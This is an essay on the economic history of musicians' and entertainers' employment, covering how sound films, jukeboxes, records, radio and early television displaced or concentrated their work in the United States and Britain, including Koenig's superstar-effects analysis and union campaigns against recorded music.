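### Projectionists, radio and the studios

Projectionists did much better. A silent projector had needed one licensed operator and a boy to help him, but most union agreements required two licensed operators for a sound projector. In Washington's white theatres, 34 assistants who had earned about $12 to $16 a week became full operators, with minimum pay of $40 to $85. Operators who already had a licence gained too, and at the first-class downtown cinemas their basic weekly wage rose from $65 to $85.

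Nationally, membership of the projectionists' and stagehands' union rose from 24,342 in 1926 to about 32,000 in 1931, and its president attributed the whole increase to projectionists. The big cinema chains claimed that the operators they had added outnumbered the 10,000 or so musicians who had lost their jobs. Figures from Washington give good reason to doubt this. The white theatres there employed 69 operators and 34 assistants before the change, 103 people in all, and 107 afterwards. If other cities were similar, most of the "new" operators were existing assistants who had been given the operator's title. The chains also had an interest in saying that sound had created as many jobs as it had destroyed.

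The musicians did not get these projection jobs. The assistants were already in the booth, and although the two unions had agreed to help each other in strikes, they had no arrangement for moving musicians into projection work. In Washington, 38 of the permanent projectionists held another regular job, 18 of them with the government. Some of the gains were short-lived. *Labor Troubles* describes how contracts that began expiring in August 1930 gave owners a chance to cut crews, and how New York operators accepted a 25% pay cut over two years. The equipment had become more reliable, so the work took less skill.

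Radio hired musicians, and its spending was growing fast. One Washington station paid local players $3,895 in 1929, $8,133 in 1930 and $35,331 in the first eight months of 1931. The 1931 spending averaged about $4,400 a month, enough to pay roughly 13 full-time musicians at cinema rates. But over four weeks in April 1931 the station used 81 players, who earned an average of $63 each for the whole period, less than a Washington theatre musician had made in one week. The investigators could not find out how many of the 81 had been unemployed, since some musicians already held more than one job.

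The film studios needed orchestras to record the new scores, and in April 1929 the *New York Times* thought this would be good business for musicians. Studios that had once kept two to four players on hand now had two or more orchestras. But one recording served every cinema that showed the film. By 1930, according to Weber, the whole film music industry employed about 250 players, all in Hollywood. He also estimated that 500 to 600 musicians in the country, excluding stars, earned a living from radio. Together, these jobs amounted to about one for every twelve that theatres had cut. Weber was campaigning against recorded music at the time and may have understated the figures, but they would have to be about ten times too low for the new jobs to have come close to replacing those lost.

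Successful composers, by contrast, could do very well. George and Ira Gershwin signed a $100,000 contract with Fox at the end of 1929, and talent scouts searched New York's cabarets for songwriters. This boom soon faded too. By June 1931, Weber was reporting that songwriters and musical directors had left Hollywood and gone home, and that production of recorded music for theatres had fallen, in some cases by 75%.

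### The same collapse in Britain

British cinemas converted to sound later, and musicians there had reason to feel safe. Izod suggests in *Screen Tests* that the gramophone had probably caused little alarm in the mid-1920s because cinemas were hiring the players whom the shrinking music halls no longer needed. In January 1928 the Musicians' Union boasted of the largest membership in its history.

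The union's Glasgow branch recorded how quickly cinema musicians in Scotland lost their jobs. In September 1929, it knew of 70 unemployed musicians in Scotland, where 14 cinemas had sound. A year later it counted between 480 and 500, and only 27 cinemas still lacked sound. By January 1931, about two dozen musicians still had work, in no more than ten cinemas in rural Scotland and the Borders.

Records for Britain as a whole are poor. Hansard (1929), the official report of debates in Parliament, records the Minister of Labour, Margaret Bondfield, admitting in December 1929 that she had no reliable information on how many musicians' jobs had been lost to talking films. According to Hansard (1931), 4,478 people who were wholly out of work were registered with employment exchanges as musicians on 22 June 1931. Bondfield could not say how many of them had lost their jobs because of sound, and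 she doubted that comparable figures existed for the period before sound films.

The number of musicians recorded as wholly unemployed is more than a quarter of the 16,000 full-time cinema jobs of 1928, but it includes musicians from every kind of work and probably misses many from cinemas. State unemployment insurance covered only musicians who worked under a contract of service and earned no more than £250 a year. Those outside the scheme had less reason to register, and anyone who had found other work or a few pupils would not be counted as wholly unemployed.

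The effects of sound films and the Depression are also harder to separate in Britain than in Washington. Izod (2020), in *When Squawkies Became Talkies*, finds from union records and the trade press that cinema owners were eager to dismiss their orchestras as soon as they could, adding to unemployment the Depression had already caused. The union lost members and subscriptions and had to dismiss some of its own organisers. Teaching, the usual fallback, offered little work because so many experienced players were unemployed that ambitious students had little reason to train, and amateurs could now hear all the music they wanted on the radio and the gramophone. When Ethel Snowden, the wife of the Chancellor of the Exchequer, asked whether unemployed musicians might do better as butchers, bakers or candlestick-makers, the union took it badly.

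### Film actors

Sound also ended the careers of some silent film stars, but *The Birth of the Talkies* calls it a myth that most of them failed. John Gilbert, a romantic lead, is the usual example of failure, because a preview audience laughed at his most serious lines in his first talking picture. The book lists others, including Joan Crawford and Gary Cooper, who became more popular. Examples can't settle how much sound harmed stars' careers, because film careers were short and unpredictable anyway.

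Hanssen's *What's Wrong with the Way I Talk?* examines the careers of nearly 10,000 actors who appeared in films between 1920 and 1940. The rate at which working actors left films for good was 30% to 50% lower in the silent era than during the changeover to sound, but only about 10% lower in the sound era that followed. Minor actors as well as stars were more likely to leave during the changeover, so the stories about famous voices describe only a small part of what happened.

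The lasting increase is more surprising, and its cause is less certain. The sound era in Hanssen's data is also the 1930s, so comparing periods can't by itself separate the effect of talking pictures from the effects of other changes in that decade. Leaving films also didn't necessarily mean losing a livelihood, since an actor could return to the stage or retire rich.

Yet Hanssen (2020) reports that the number of actors cast in feature films rose substantially in the sound era, despite a higher rate of exit. Sound changed which actors the studios wanted, but each new film still needed a cast, so growing demand created more parts for actors without restoring the jobs of cinema musicians.

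Film extras did not share in the additional work. Early talking pictures had small casts and fewer crowd scenes, and extras as a group earned $333,000 less in 1928 than in 1927. By 1930 the studios' casting agency had 17,541 people registered and work for about 800 of them a day, at $9.13 each.

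## How did records replace bands in bars, dance halls and radio studios?

Most cinemas dismissed their musicians within a few years of the first sound films, because every film now came with its own music. Bars, radio stations and dance halls could still choose between a band and a record every night, and the change there took about fifty years. The owner usually made that choice before the customers arrived.

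### The owner's calculation

A hypothetical bar draws 100 customers on a night without music, and each spends $10. A band costs $400 a night and draws 60 more customers, who spend $600, so the owner hires it. Then someone offers him records for $20 a night. They draw 30 more customers than having no music does.

| | Customers | Takings | Cost of music | Left for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No music | 100 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
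| Band | 160 | $1,600 | $400 | $1,200 |
| Records | 130 | $1,300 | $20 | $1,280 |

The band still draws 30 more people than the records, but those 30 spend only $300, and the owner saves $380 by dropping the band. He would drop it even if all 160 customers preferred it, because 130 of them would come anyway.

Charging an extra 50 cents a head would make the band as profitable as records, provided the higher price kept nobody away. Some venues did charge more when they had live music, but a nearby bar with a record player could then undercut them.

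The band costs $380 more than records, so it has to draw 38 more customers than records would to justify the expense. A big hall might manage that on a Saturday, but a small bar on a Monday has little chance, so bands should disappear first from small places and quiet nights. More expensive records could also keep the band in work, but they would have to cost more than $100 a night.

### Jukeboxes and wired music

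American bars took up recorded music early. Jukeboxes kept the American record industry going in the Depression, when few people were buying records for their homes, according to *Record Hops to Raves* (Thornton, 1993), a history of British dance clubs. *The Musicians and Petrillo* (Leiter, 1953), a history of the American musicians' union, puts the number of jukeboxes at more than half a million by the early 1950s. *Time* reported in the late 1940s that each machine took between $10 and $35 a week. Even a bar owner who had to share this with the machine's supplier made money from music instead of paying for it.

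Nobody counted the jobs that jukeboxes replaced. Leiter infers from the number of machines in cafes and restaurants that hundreds of musicians lost work, and he says that many small towns stopped using their two- or three-piece bands. He also notes that many jukeboxes stood in small places where they had not displaced anyone. "Hundreds" would mean that fewer than one machine in 500 displaced a musician. That seems low if many small towns did stop using their bands, but any estimate is a guess.

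Hotels and restaurants could also subscribe to Muzak, a company that played specially made recordings at a central station and sent them out by wire. Leiter thinks this did the most harm to hotel salon ensembles and restaurant string orchestras, which played almost entirely background music. In 1938 Muzak promised the New York branch of the union that it would not supply any place that planned to replace live musicians. The union was afraid to fully enforce this promise because Muzak could have switched to ordinary records.

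The union's membership is a poor measure of how much work musicians had. It fell from 146,326 in 1929 to 101,111 in 1934, then rose to about 216,000 in 1947, while jukeboxes were spreading. The end of Prohibition in 1933 helped, because nightclubs and restaurants that could sell alcohol again had a reason to hire bands. But by one estimate from 1947, only 32,400 members, or 15%, lived entirely from music, and more than 86,000 had stopped playing for lack of work or because they had developed other interests. Leiter warns that nobody had studied the members' working lives accurately.

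Owners could also avoid a tax by switching to a jukebox. In the early 1950s the union was campaigning against this tax, a 20% amusement tax on the prices charged by venues with live musicians. In the example, the tax on $1,600 is $320. An owner who paid it himself would keep only $880 with the band, less than he would make with no music. The tax may therefore explain some of the job losses that seemed to be caused by jukeboxes.

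### Radio stations

In the early 1920s musicians played on the radio for free because they wanted the publicity. Once the union set wages for radio work, stations found that records often did just as well. Leiter says many stations deliberately let listeners believe a band was playing in the studio, although regulators required them to announce recordings. Station managers presumably thought listeners would mind hearing a record instead of a live band.

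By the early 1940s music took up nearly 75% of radio airtime, and more than half of it was recorded. Radio stations bought only 1% of the records sold in the United States, compared with 19% for jukeboxes and 80% for homes, because a station could reach a whole city with one copy. The New York station WNEW, where the disc jockey Martin Block presented *Make Believe Ballroom*, took in over a million dollars a year while giving musicians very little work.

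In 1949, fewer than a quarter of the roughly 2,100 licensed AM stations employed musicians year-round. Those stations had 2,450 staff musicians, who earned an average of about $4,400. Leiter reports that the number of staff musicians had fallen since 1940, even though there were more stations, and that it kept falling after 1949 except at the networks.

But most of the stations without musicians had never employed any. The union accepted that at least half of all stations earned too little to hire a band. A federal panel that heard the union's dispute with the record companies during the Second World War concluded that broadcasting had not displaced live music. That goes too far, given the fall in staff numbers, but the remaining 2,450 were still several times the 500 or 600 musicians Weber thought radio supported around 1930. Some of those jobs existed only because the union had pressed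 stations to create them. Records probably did more to stop radio from becoming a large employer of musicians than to destroy existing radio jobs.

### From Monday to Saturday in British dance halls

British musicians depended heavily on dances after the cinemas dismissed them. Thornton says that most union members were working in dance bands in the late 1940s and that few made a living that way by 1993, but she gives no count for either date. Union membership figures cannot replace those counts, because the largest recorded fall, from 20,000 in 1925 to under 7,000 in 1934, came mainly from the cinema dismissals. *Cooperation and Conflict* (Williamson, 2014), a study based on the union's archive, finds that membership grew again after the Second World War.

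Memories are also unreliable, and make live music seem more common than it was. When Thornton asked people whether they had danced to records before rock and roll, they tended to remember the bands but not the occasions when there was no band.

Schools, youth clubs and town halls, which had little money, were the first places to use records for dancing. In 1949 the Musicians' Union warned that in almost every town the man who ran the radio shop would supply music for a dance at a small fraction of a good band's fee. *Rock, Roll and 45s* describes teenagers in the 1950s dancing in youth clubs and coffee bars to a jukebox or somebody's portable record player.

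In the 1940s, larger halls began playing records during the main band's breaks instead of hiring a second band. Lunchtime record sessions followed in the 1950s. In one week of November 1963, the Scene, a well-known London club, played records from Monday to Wednesday and had live acts from Thursday to Sunday. During the 1970s, records replaced live acts on Fridays and Saturdays too.

Up to this point, owners behaved as the example predicts and dropped bands first on the nights when bands drew the fewest extra people. But by the late 1980s, many venues had disc jockeys at weekends and bands early in the week. Cost alone can't explain this reversal, because if bands had still drawn more dancers than records did, owners would have kept them on Saturdays the longest. Owners must have come to believe that records would fill the room better.

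Few people in 1962 would have predicted that records would replace bands. London already had a club called La Discotheque, and Lindsay's *Dancehalls, Glitterballs and DJs* describes provincial cities getting their own discotheques two or three years later. The name came from Paris. Haslam recounts that the German occupiers banned jazz there, and fans went to illicit cellars to hear it on records. But the Peppermint Lounge, the New York club that took off in 1961, still had live bands. When Kevin Donovan opened a discotheque in Hanley, near Stoke-on-Trent, in 1962, only ten to fifty people a night came to a room that held 500, and it filled up only when he booked bands. He recalled in his memoirs that local people saw no point in paying for records they could hear on the radio for free.

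Customers could get cheaper drinks when owners dropped their bands. In 1965 the American trade paper *Billboard* reported that a Detroit lounge with a discotheque could sell drinks for 15 or 20 cents less than clubs with live entertainment. Stories like this helped sell discotheque equipment, so the lounge may not be typical.

Housing also had an effect. A ballroom owner told *Melody Maker* in 1959 that young people had moved out to new estates and went to record hops in small halls near home. He said they came into town once a week, and he could not keep a ballroom going on one night's trade. City-centre ballrooms would have had trouble even without records, but records made it much cheaper to hold a dance in a small suburban hall.

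### Better equipment and the disc jockey

Record players in the 1950s could not fill a large ballroom with good sound, which protected the bands there for a while. Vinyl discs sounded better than shellac ones, weighed less and broke less easily, so it became practical to carry a night's music to a hall. Amplifiers and loudspeakers improved more slowly. Thornton says that even in the early 1960s few discotheques could produce deep bass or sound that reached the whole room.

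Another weakness of records was the silence between them. In 1965 the jukebox maker Seeburg issued discs with three tunes on each side, which ran together for seven and a half minutes. According to Frith, Brennan and colleagues, early disco disc jockeys used two turntables because they found that dancers liked longer records and did not want anything to break their mood. Some American disc jockeys recorded their own extended versions on tape. Record companies copied the idea in the 1970s with the twelve-inch single, which had long instrumental passages where disc jockeys could blend one record into the next.

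Disc jockeys restored some of the judgement that was lost when jukeboxes replaced bands. Variety (1941) described a restaurant that hired a former radio announcer to play records and take requests from seven in the evening until three in the morning. He could play soft music for diners and louder music for the drinkers who came later, and the owners planned to get rid of their jukebox. If the bar in the example pays a disc jockey $100, it covers his fee if he draws ten more customers than records playing on their own would.

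Disc jockeying was new work, but one person did it instead of a whole band, and it often paid badly. In 1975 a mobile disc jockey told *Melody Maker* that his team hired its own halls and kept the door money because it could not otherwise earn more than £10 a night. Most British disc jockeys had another job.

### Permission to play records

Getting permission to play records was hardly an obstacle for American venues. A federal appeals court ruled in 1940 that a bandleader's rights in a performance ended when the record was sold, so radio stations could play it without his consent. Composers could collect royalties from stations, but the musicians on the record could not.

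British record companies also allowed public playing at first, telling a government committee in 1909 that anyone who bought a record should be free to play it in public because this advertised the music. They changed their minds when sales collapsed in the Depression. One of them successfully sued Stephen Carwardine, a Bristol restaurant owner, for playing a record to his customers in 1933. The companies then set up PPL to sell licences.

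From 1946 PPL's licences prohibited using records to replace a band where it was reasonable to expect one. This threatened an owner's savings much more than the fee did, because the bar in the example saves nothing by buying records if it has to employ the band anyway. Thornton thinks the rule gave musicians some work and delayed investment in jukeboxes and permanent sound systems, which may partly explain why British dance halls changed so much later than American bars.

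The rule could make owners pay for a band even when dancers didn't want to hear one. Musicians on the "northern soul" circuit, where white working-class dancers in the north of England gathered to hear obscure black American records, said they played very early or very late, to empty rooms, so that the club could keep its licence. If they played at the height of the evening, the dancers went to the bar. One London club's licence required a trio, but the trio never performed.

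In 1987 PPL limited its requirement to employ musicians to sessions with an average attendance above 150, which exempted about three quarters of the venues it had covered. Over the next nine months PPL issued 3,669 licences for featured music, only 707 of which had any condition about employing musicians. In 1988 the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, Britain's competition regulator, recommended that PPL drop the condition. The government agreed (Hansard, 1988) and a year later decided to carry out the recommendations with only minor changes (Hansard, 1989).

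### Dancers who wanted the record itself

The commission accepted the dance-hall owners' arguments that musicians could not reproduce the sound of dance records on stage and that audiences preferred the recorded sound. These arguments served the owners' interests, but a Musicians' Union representative said much the same in 1990, against the union's own interest. He admitted that live music was no longer fashionable and that well-known disc jockeys and the latest remixes drew people to clubs.

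Thornton traces this preference to rock and roll. British teenagers first heard the music on American records. One of them later remembered that the records had the real sound and tempo, while the house band played tidied-up versions. By 1961 even PPL thought it unreasonable to require musicians at rock and roll dances, though it still required them at other dances.

Early records mostly documented performances. Magnetic tape later let producers edit together a performance that had never taken place, and synthesizers and samplers let them make music that no group of players had ever performed. A band that played such a piece on stage was copying the record. For a time, "cover" bands made a living this way. Audiences judged them by how closely they matched the record, and some bands took names such as Disc Doubles.

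In the early 1950s the union complained that promoters advertised dances so as to hide that there would be no band. By the 1970s records were the attraction for northern soul dancers, who wanted to hear particular recordings. In 1974 a club in Blackpool advertised its disc jockeys with the words "We have records that no one else has."

This contradicts the first section's model, which assumes that everybody prefers live music to recordings. If a record draws more dancers than a band, the owner has no reason to hire the band even if it plays for free, so bands could not have kept those jobs by lowering their fees.

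Musicians had some part in this. Many union members despised rock and roll, and one union report called it "gimmick-ridden" rubbish. Until well into the 1960s, the union's agreements with the big ballroom chains covered only musicians employed by dance-band leaders, so the chains could pay the new beat groups less. Some teenagers may have preferred records because the available bands would not play the music they liked, or played it badly.

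It is harder to tell when audiences stopped noticing the difference between records and a band. In 1953 a union member reported that about 300 teenagers in West Bromwich were jiving without realising there was no band. Thornton suspects the report was exaggerated, and the union liked such stories because they suggested that people needed warning. But if the report is even roughly true, the dancers cared more about the evening than about the musicians.

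### Where bands held on

Theatre producers faced the same calculation about orchestras as bar owners did about bands. People buy tickets for a musical, a ballet or a casino show mainly to see the performers on stage, so a producer can ask how many would stay away if the music were recorded. A union member who went to a musical play in the mid-1950s said the recorded music fitted the action so well that the people beside him refused to believe there was no orchestra.

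Live musicians have an advantage in theatres that they lack in bars, because they can follow a singer who slows down or a dancer who holds a pose. Leiter reports that in 1950 American theatres still employed 1,471 musicians for plays and musicals and 808 for opera and ballet. The work was far from steady, and those in opera and ballet earned about $1,250 each from it that year, less than a third of what a staff musician earned in radio.

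Musicians also used recordings in performances that people thought of as live. *Rolling Stone* estimated in 1990 that at least a quarter of what audiences heard at arena shows was prerecorded. Few people seemed to object until they learned that some singers might be miming.

The dance bands that lasted longest played on busy nights in large rooms, or for ballroom dancers devoted to the older styles. Other bands survived because someone else covered the cost. By the early 1990s, local councils and student unions were subsidising many British venues, record companies were paying for tours to promote new acts, and many pub musicians played for pleasure. Large concerts, where people paid to see a particular performer, had become a separate business.

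Weddings and private parties are different because the guests come whatever the music is. A band brings in no extra money, so the host has to want one enough to pay the whole difference in price over recorded music. By 1957, people in Britain could hire an evening's recorded music for a party, with no disc jockey. A host who prefers a band can still hire one, but a customer in a bar has to hope that enough other people would stay away without one.

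## Who gained and who lost when television arrived?

The Depression makes it hard to measure how much sound films and jukeboxes hurt musicians, but the evidence on American television is better. Under a government plan, stations opened in some cities years before others, and a technical mistake then delayed stations in a group of cities that were next in line. *Technical Change and Superstar Effects* (Koenig, 2023) compares these places to estimate television's effect on local performers. A few became very well paid, while middle-paid work shrank and the total number of jobs fell.

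Television was therefore a cheap substitute that kept most live performers' audiences at home, but for a few performers it was a scale technology, meaning that it let each of them serve a much larger audience.

### Why the best act can earn so much more

The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) how such a technology could make a few people rich. He began with the fact that some performers are better than others. In many trades this matters little, because an employer who can't get the best worker can hire two ordinary ones, but that doesn't work in entertainment. In the American Economic Association article *Testing the “superstar hypothesis”* (2023), Koenig says that watching two mediocre comedians is much less rewarding than seeing one good show.

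Being better is worth more when the audience is larger. Suppose the best comedian in town is worth one cent more per spectator than the second best. He is then worth $5 more a night in a theatre with 500 seats, and $500 more on a television station with 50,000 viewers. The possible gap in pay has grown a hundredfold, although he is no funnier than before. The second-best comedian also faces new competition, because people who used to pay to see him can now watch the best one at home.

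Rosen thought stars were more talented than other performers, but by much less than their incomes suggested. Adler notes in *Stardom and Talent* (2005) that economists disagree about this. In Adler's own theory, stars need not be more talented at all. People enjoy an artist more when others know the artist too, so an early lead can grow by itself.

### Koenig's formula

Koenig turned Rosen's idea into testable predictions. In his model, each theatre hires one performer and earns revenue of π(st)^(1/φ), where s is the theatre's size, t is the performer's talent and π is the price of entertainment. Because size and talent are multiplied, the best performer is worth most to the biggest theatre and works there.

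The remaining symbol, φ, measures how hard it is to serve a large audience, and a scale technology lowers it. If φ is 2, a theatre four times as big brings in only twice as much money. If φ falls to 1.5, it brings in about two and a half times as much.

Sizes and talents both follow Pareto distributions, which have many small values and a few enormous ones. The number α measures how unequal the theatres are in size, and β measures how unequal the performers are in talent. If p is the share of performers who earn more than some income ω, then

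ln(p) = γ₀ − γ₁φ

where γ₀ = [φ/(α + β)] × ln[βπ/(α + β)] and γ₁ = ln(ω)/(α + β).

Without logarithms, the formula is p = (W/ω)^(φ/(α + β)), where W is βπ/(α + β), the lowest income in the trade. Since W/ω is less than 1, a smaller φ makes p larger, and the effect is strongest at the highest incomes. But stars who serve more people also push down the price of entertainment, π, which lowers W.

Koenig derives four predictions about what happens when a scale technology arrives. More performers should reach extremely high incomes. The proportional increase should be larger at higher incomes, so that even among stars the highest earners gain most. Fewer performers should earn middling incomes. Total employment should fall, because some performers can now do better in another job.

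A made-up example with a million performers shows how these fit together. In it, α + β is 1, and television lowers φ from 2 to 1.5 and halves the price of entertainment.

| Annual income of at least | Performers before | Performers after |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1,000,000 | 354,000 |
| $2,000 | 250,000 | 125,000 |
| $10,000 | 10,000 | 11,200 |
| $100,000 | 100 | 354 |
| $1,000,000 | 1 | 11 |

The number of performers earning at least $2,000 halves, while the number earning at least $100,000 more than triples. The lowest income falls from $1,000 to $500. If other jobs pay $800, about half the performers now have a reason to leave, although the price would recover a little as they left.

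All the losses in the example come from the fall in price. The third prediction therefore fails if people buy much more entertainment when it gets cheaper, as they once did with the cotton Bessen describes.

### Television when it was local

Early stations had to make most of their shows near their own antennas. They relayed few programmes from other cities because the pictures were poor. Koenig dates this period of local filming from 1941 to 1955. In *The rise of TV shows how technological change can lead to superstar wages* (König, 2020), an article for general readers, he compares a new station to a giant local theatre with room for the whole population.

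*Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow, 2006) reports that in many markets the share of homes with a television rose from zero to 70% in roughly five years. Even in the earliest years, the average household with a television watched more than four hours a day.

Korla Pandit was one of the performers who benefited from television. In 1949 he began playing the organ on KTLA in Los Angeles, dressed in a suit and a jewelled turban, and according to PopMatters he made more than 900 episodes. Koenig reports that he won a local television magazine's poll for the local personality who most deserved national recognition.

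Pandit claimed to be Indian, but he was John Roland Redd, a Black American from Missouri. According to Bourlin (2013), in *Korla Pandit (1921-1998)*, he took on the role to have a career that would have been closed to him under his real identity. The white musicians' union, whose members were well paid, did not admit him, so he had been playing in the clubs of Central Avenue. Redd had the same talent before and after he adopted the role, so ability alone did not decide who became a local star.

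### What happened to pay

Koenig divided the mainland United States into 722 local labour markets, each made up of a town or city and the area its workers commute from. He used the censuses of 1940, 1950, 1960 and 1970 to follow five occupations: actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers. In 1949, stations were filming in about 5% of these markets. Koenig compared how pay changed there with how it changed elsewhere, so that anything affecting, say, musicians nationwide would cancel out.

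He first counted the local entertainers whose wages put them in the top 1% of all American earners, a threshold of about $8,000 in the 1950 census. He divided that count by a fixed number of entertainers rather than by the number still working. Otherwise, if half the performers in a town had lost their jobs and the high earners had kept theirs, the share of high earners would have doubled without anyone getting a raise.

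A television station raised the share of local entertainers in the national top 1% from about 4% to about 8%, though an increase of anywhere from about 2 to 7 points would fit the data. When Koenig instead measured the number of high-earning entertainers relative to the local population, it still more than doubled.

The gains shrank quickly below that level. The number of entertainers between the 95th and 99th percentiles of American pay rose by about half, but the estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no change. The increase was smaller still between the 90th and 95th percentiles. The number fell in every band from the 25th percentile to the 90th, which covers most people who made an ordinary living from entertainment. It rose among the lowest-paid quarter of American earners.

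Koenig also estimates the share of local entertainers' income that went to the top earners. With a new station, the share of the top 10% rose by 26%, the top 1% by 57% and the top 0.1% by 97%. These estimates support the prediction that gains increase towards the very top, but less strongly than three independent findings would. The census did not record the largest incomes exactly, and few towns had enough entertainers to measure a top 0.1%, so Koenig filled the gaps by assuming a Pareto distribution. Under that assumption, any widening of the gap between stars and the rest changes the three shares in a fixed ratio. His estimates match that ratio almost exactly, so they amount to a single finding. The comparison of pay bands is better evidence because it doesn't depend on this assumption.

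Koenig finds that top incomes rose sharply in markets with several stations but barely grew in markets with only one, so a bigger audience alone was not enough to raise a star's pay. The result was similar in one-station markets where the government had blocked a second station. The estimates are imprecise, but a plausible explanation is that a performer with only one possible employer has little bargaining power. When KTLA's manager gave Pandit his show, one condition was that he also play for free on the station's puppet programme.

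Even where stations competed, they did not pass most of the extra money on to stars. In an earlier draft, Koenig estimates that top entertainers' audiences nearly tripled and that stars received roughly a fifth of the extra revenue. In his 2020 article, he says audiences quadrupled, so the audience and revenue figures are rougher than those for pay.

### What happened to jobs

Television signals travelled well beyond the cities where stations made their shows, so many places faced competition from television but had no studio. Performers there had no chance of becoming television stars. Koenig measured the effect on jobs by comparing areas that could receive a signal with areas that could not.

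He finds that a television signal reduced the number of local entertainers by about 13%. This is the least certain of his main results, because the data are consistent with a loss of anywhere from about 1% to 22%. When he adjusts for differences in local population, such as age and density, the estimate falls slightly and the range just includes zero. Adding the 1930 census hardly changes the result, and there is no sign in that data that entertainers in these areas were already losing ground before the signal arrived.

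By the central estimates, for every 100 entertainers in a city with a new station, about four more reached the national top 1% and about 13 jobs disappeared. Towns that only received the signal also lost jobs, but no additional entertainers there reached the top 1%.

The census probably misses some of the damage. It records only one occupation per person, so a shop assistant who played in a band at weekends does not count as a musician and may have lost his bookings without appearing in these figures. The pay data cover only wages and salaries, which leaves out what many performers earn from self-employment. Both problems existed before and after television arrived, which limits how much they distort a comparison over time.

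Changes in the census categories are more awkward. The 1970 census had no separate category for athletes. It also moved about 9,000 people into the group of other entertainers, where they made up around 40% of the total. To remove music and dance teachers, Koenig had to use industry codes whose coverage varied widely between censuses. These changes were nationwide, so they should affect places with and without television alike. He also gets similar results when he leaves out 1970.

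### Was it really television?

Cities with early stations were larger than most, so something other than television could have raised their top performers' pay in the 1940s. Census data are little help in checking this because the census first asked about wages in 1940, leaving only one observation from before television. Koenig also used state tax figures from 1916 for actors and athletes. These show no clear earlier trend, but they are too imprecise to rule one out.

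The mistake in the government's plan provides a much better test. In 1948 the Federal Communications Commission, which licensed stations, discovered that it had miscalculated how far signals travelled, and neighbouring stations were interfering with each other. It stopped issuing licences for four years, so several places that had been about to get a station did not. If a general boom in large cities had created the new high earners, their number should have risen in these places too, but Koenig finds no increase there.

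The frozen cities ranked lower in the government's order of priority, which depended partly on population, so they differed from the cities with stations, but much less than a random selection of American towns would have. When Koenig compares only these two groups, he finds that pay at the 99th percentile of local entertainers rose by about 20% with each station.

The frozen licences provide a weaker check on the employment result. Koenig finds no fall in entertainers' jobs in the areas the blocked stations would have reached, but a fall of about 10% is within his margin of error.

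Koenig also looked at doctors, engineers, managers and other well-paid people in the cities that did get stations. A local boom should have raised their pay too, but on average the number in the national top 1% did not change. The number of doctors seems to have fallen, while the number of managers rose. When Koenig compared entertainers directly with these other occupations in the same city, the gain from television was still about four points.

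The last check uses the arrival of the videotape recorder in 1956, which let stations broadcast recordings of shows from elsewhere instead of making their own. If local filming had created the local stars, their advantage should then have disappeared, and in Koenig's main analysis it did. By the 1970 census, the difference between cities with and without early stations was back to what it had been before television. In his coarser figures for whole states, the advantage had almost gone by 1960, but more than a third of it had returned by 1970, possibly because national production had settled in a few states.

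Pandit's decline fits the theory, but its timing fits less well, because recorded performances were already travelling between cities before videotape. He left KTLA in the early 1950s to work for Louis Snader, who made short musical films and sent them to stations around the country. KTLA and later Snader replaced him with Liberace, another keyboard player, who used the same sets and played some of the same repertoire. A flyer from the early 1960s advertises a Pandit concert at a supermarket in Tiburon, California, and Koenig reports that he also went back to teaching piano.

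Koenig's estimates cover cities in television's early years and can't be extended to the country as a whole. Once local filming ended and everyone could watch the same national programmes, no part of the country remained without television to serve as a comparison. The estimates therefore leave out the much larger audiences that came later. National stars continued to do very well. Koenig's draft cites research on tax records showing that by 1993 entertainers were one of the five most important occupations in the top 0.1% of American incomes.

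### Old stars and new ones

Television could also have produced these results by rewarding different people, such as a comedian who was hopeless in a large theatre but excellent in close-up. To check, Koenig looked up the top 100 or so television entertainers from a 1949 yearbook in the 1940 census. Of the 59 he found, about 60% had already been in the top tenth of earners, after adjusting for age, education and sex, and fewer than 5% had been in the bottom tenth.

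In the late 1940s, the trade press complained that television was taking stars from other kinds of shows instead of developing its own. Early stations often broadcast vaudeville acts, so stage experience was useful. This evidence supports Koenig's view that television mostly increased the rewards for people who were already successful. It doesn't settle the argument between Rosen and Adler, because a performer who was well paid in 1940 might have been talented, already famous or both.

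Stars might also have moved to the cities with stations, which would have raised top pay there without raising it overall. But Koenig finds in census data that entertainers in places with and without stations were about equally likely to have moved recently. Even the largest amount of movement that fits his data would explain only a quarter of the rise in top pay.

### When an act is easy to replace

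Television hurt some kinds of live entertainment more than others. Koenig's 2020 article reports that spending at county fairs fell by 5% when a television signal became available. Shows that competed directly with television lost more than attractions that were more immersive and less like it.

Koenig expects a scale technology to create stars only where customers care who does the work and cannot easily replace that person. Where people can learn the necessary skills and workers are close substitutes, he expects a much smaller effect.

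## Did strikes, levies and public campaigns save the work?

Between 1927 and 1948, American musicians fought cheap substitutes through their union. They went on strike, asked the public to stay loyal to live music, refused to make records and pressed employers to hire a set number of players. Composers and record companies relied on copyright instead. These efforts raised a good deal of money, but little of it went to people who had lost work. Attempts to keep musicians playing worked mainly where employers still needed union members for something else.

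### Strikes in the cinemas

Musicians in St. Louis won two strikes against sound films in 1927. Allegro reports that they received seven weeks' full pay without playing, because the films already had sound. Other branches of the American Federation of Musicians struck in 1928, in cities including Des Moines, Seattle and Chicago, but dismissals continued. At the Strand in Akron, Ohio, the orchestra's contract kept it in the pit for six hours on Sundays and three on weekdays, but it played for only 15 minutes a day, according to TIME's *Music* (1929).

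Striking gave musicians little leverage over a cinema with sound equipment, because it could carry on without them. The most they could win was pay for the rest of their contracts.

### An appeal to audiences

The union then turned to the public. From late 1929 it ran advertisements against "canned music" in 798 newspapers and 24 magazines. One showed an iron man ripping the strings out of a harp while a dog howled and an angel cried. The union argued that recordings debased the art, and it avoided presenting the dispute as workers against machines. In early 1930 it founded the Music Defense League, which anyone could join by sending in a coupon. It received more than three million coupons.

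Leiter puts the campaign's cost at nearly a million dollars over two years. Pessimists Archive's *When Hollywood Union Members Embraced Artificial Music* describes the campaign as a waste of members' money and puts the cost at $9 million in 2025 dollars. That is roughly half a million dollars at the time, so the figure may cover only one year.

Signing a coupon was free and committed nobody to anything. Leiter thinks the campaign slowed the dismissals a little, but he has no figures to show it. The number of musicians in theatres more than halved between 1930–31 and 1934, to 4,100, and was almost the same in 1950. During the campaign, a New York newspaper asked six people about cinema orchestras, and five wanted them back. As in the first section's model, people could prefer live music without paying for it. Labels on AI-generated music have the same weakness, since they save musicians' work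 only if listeners act on them.

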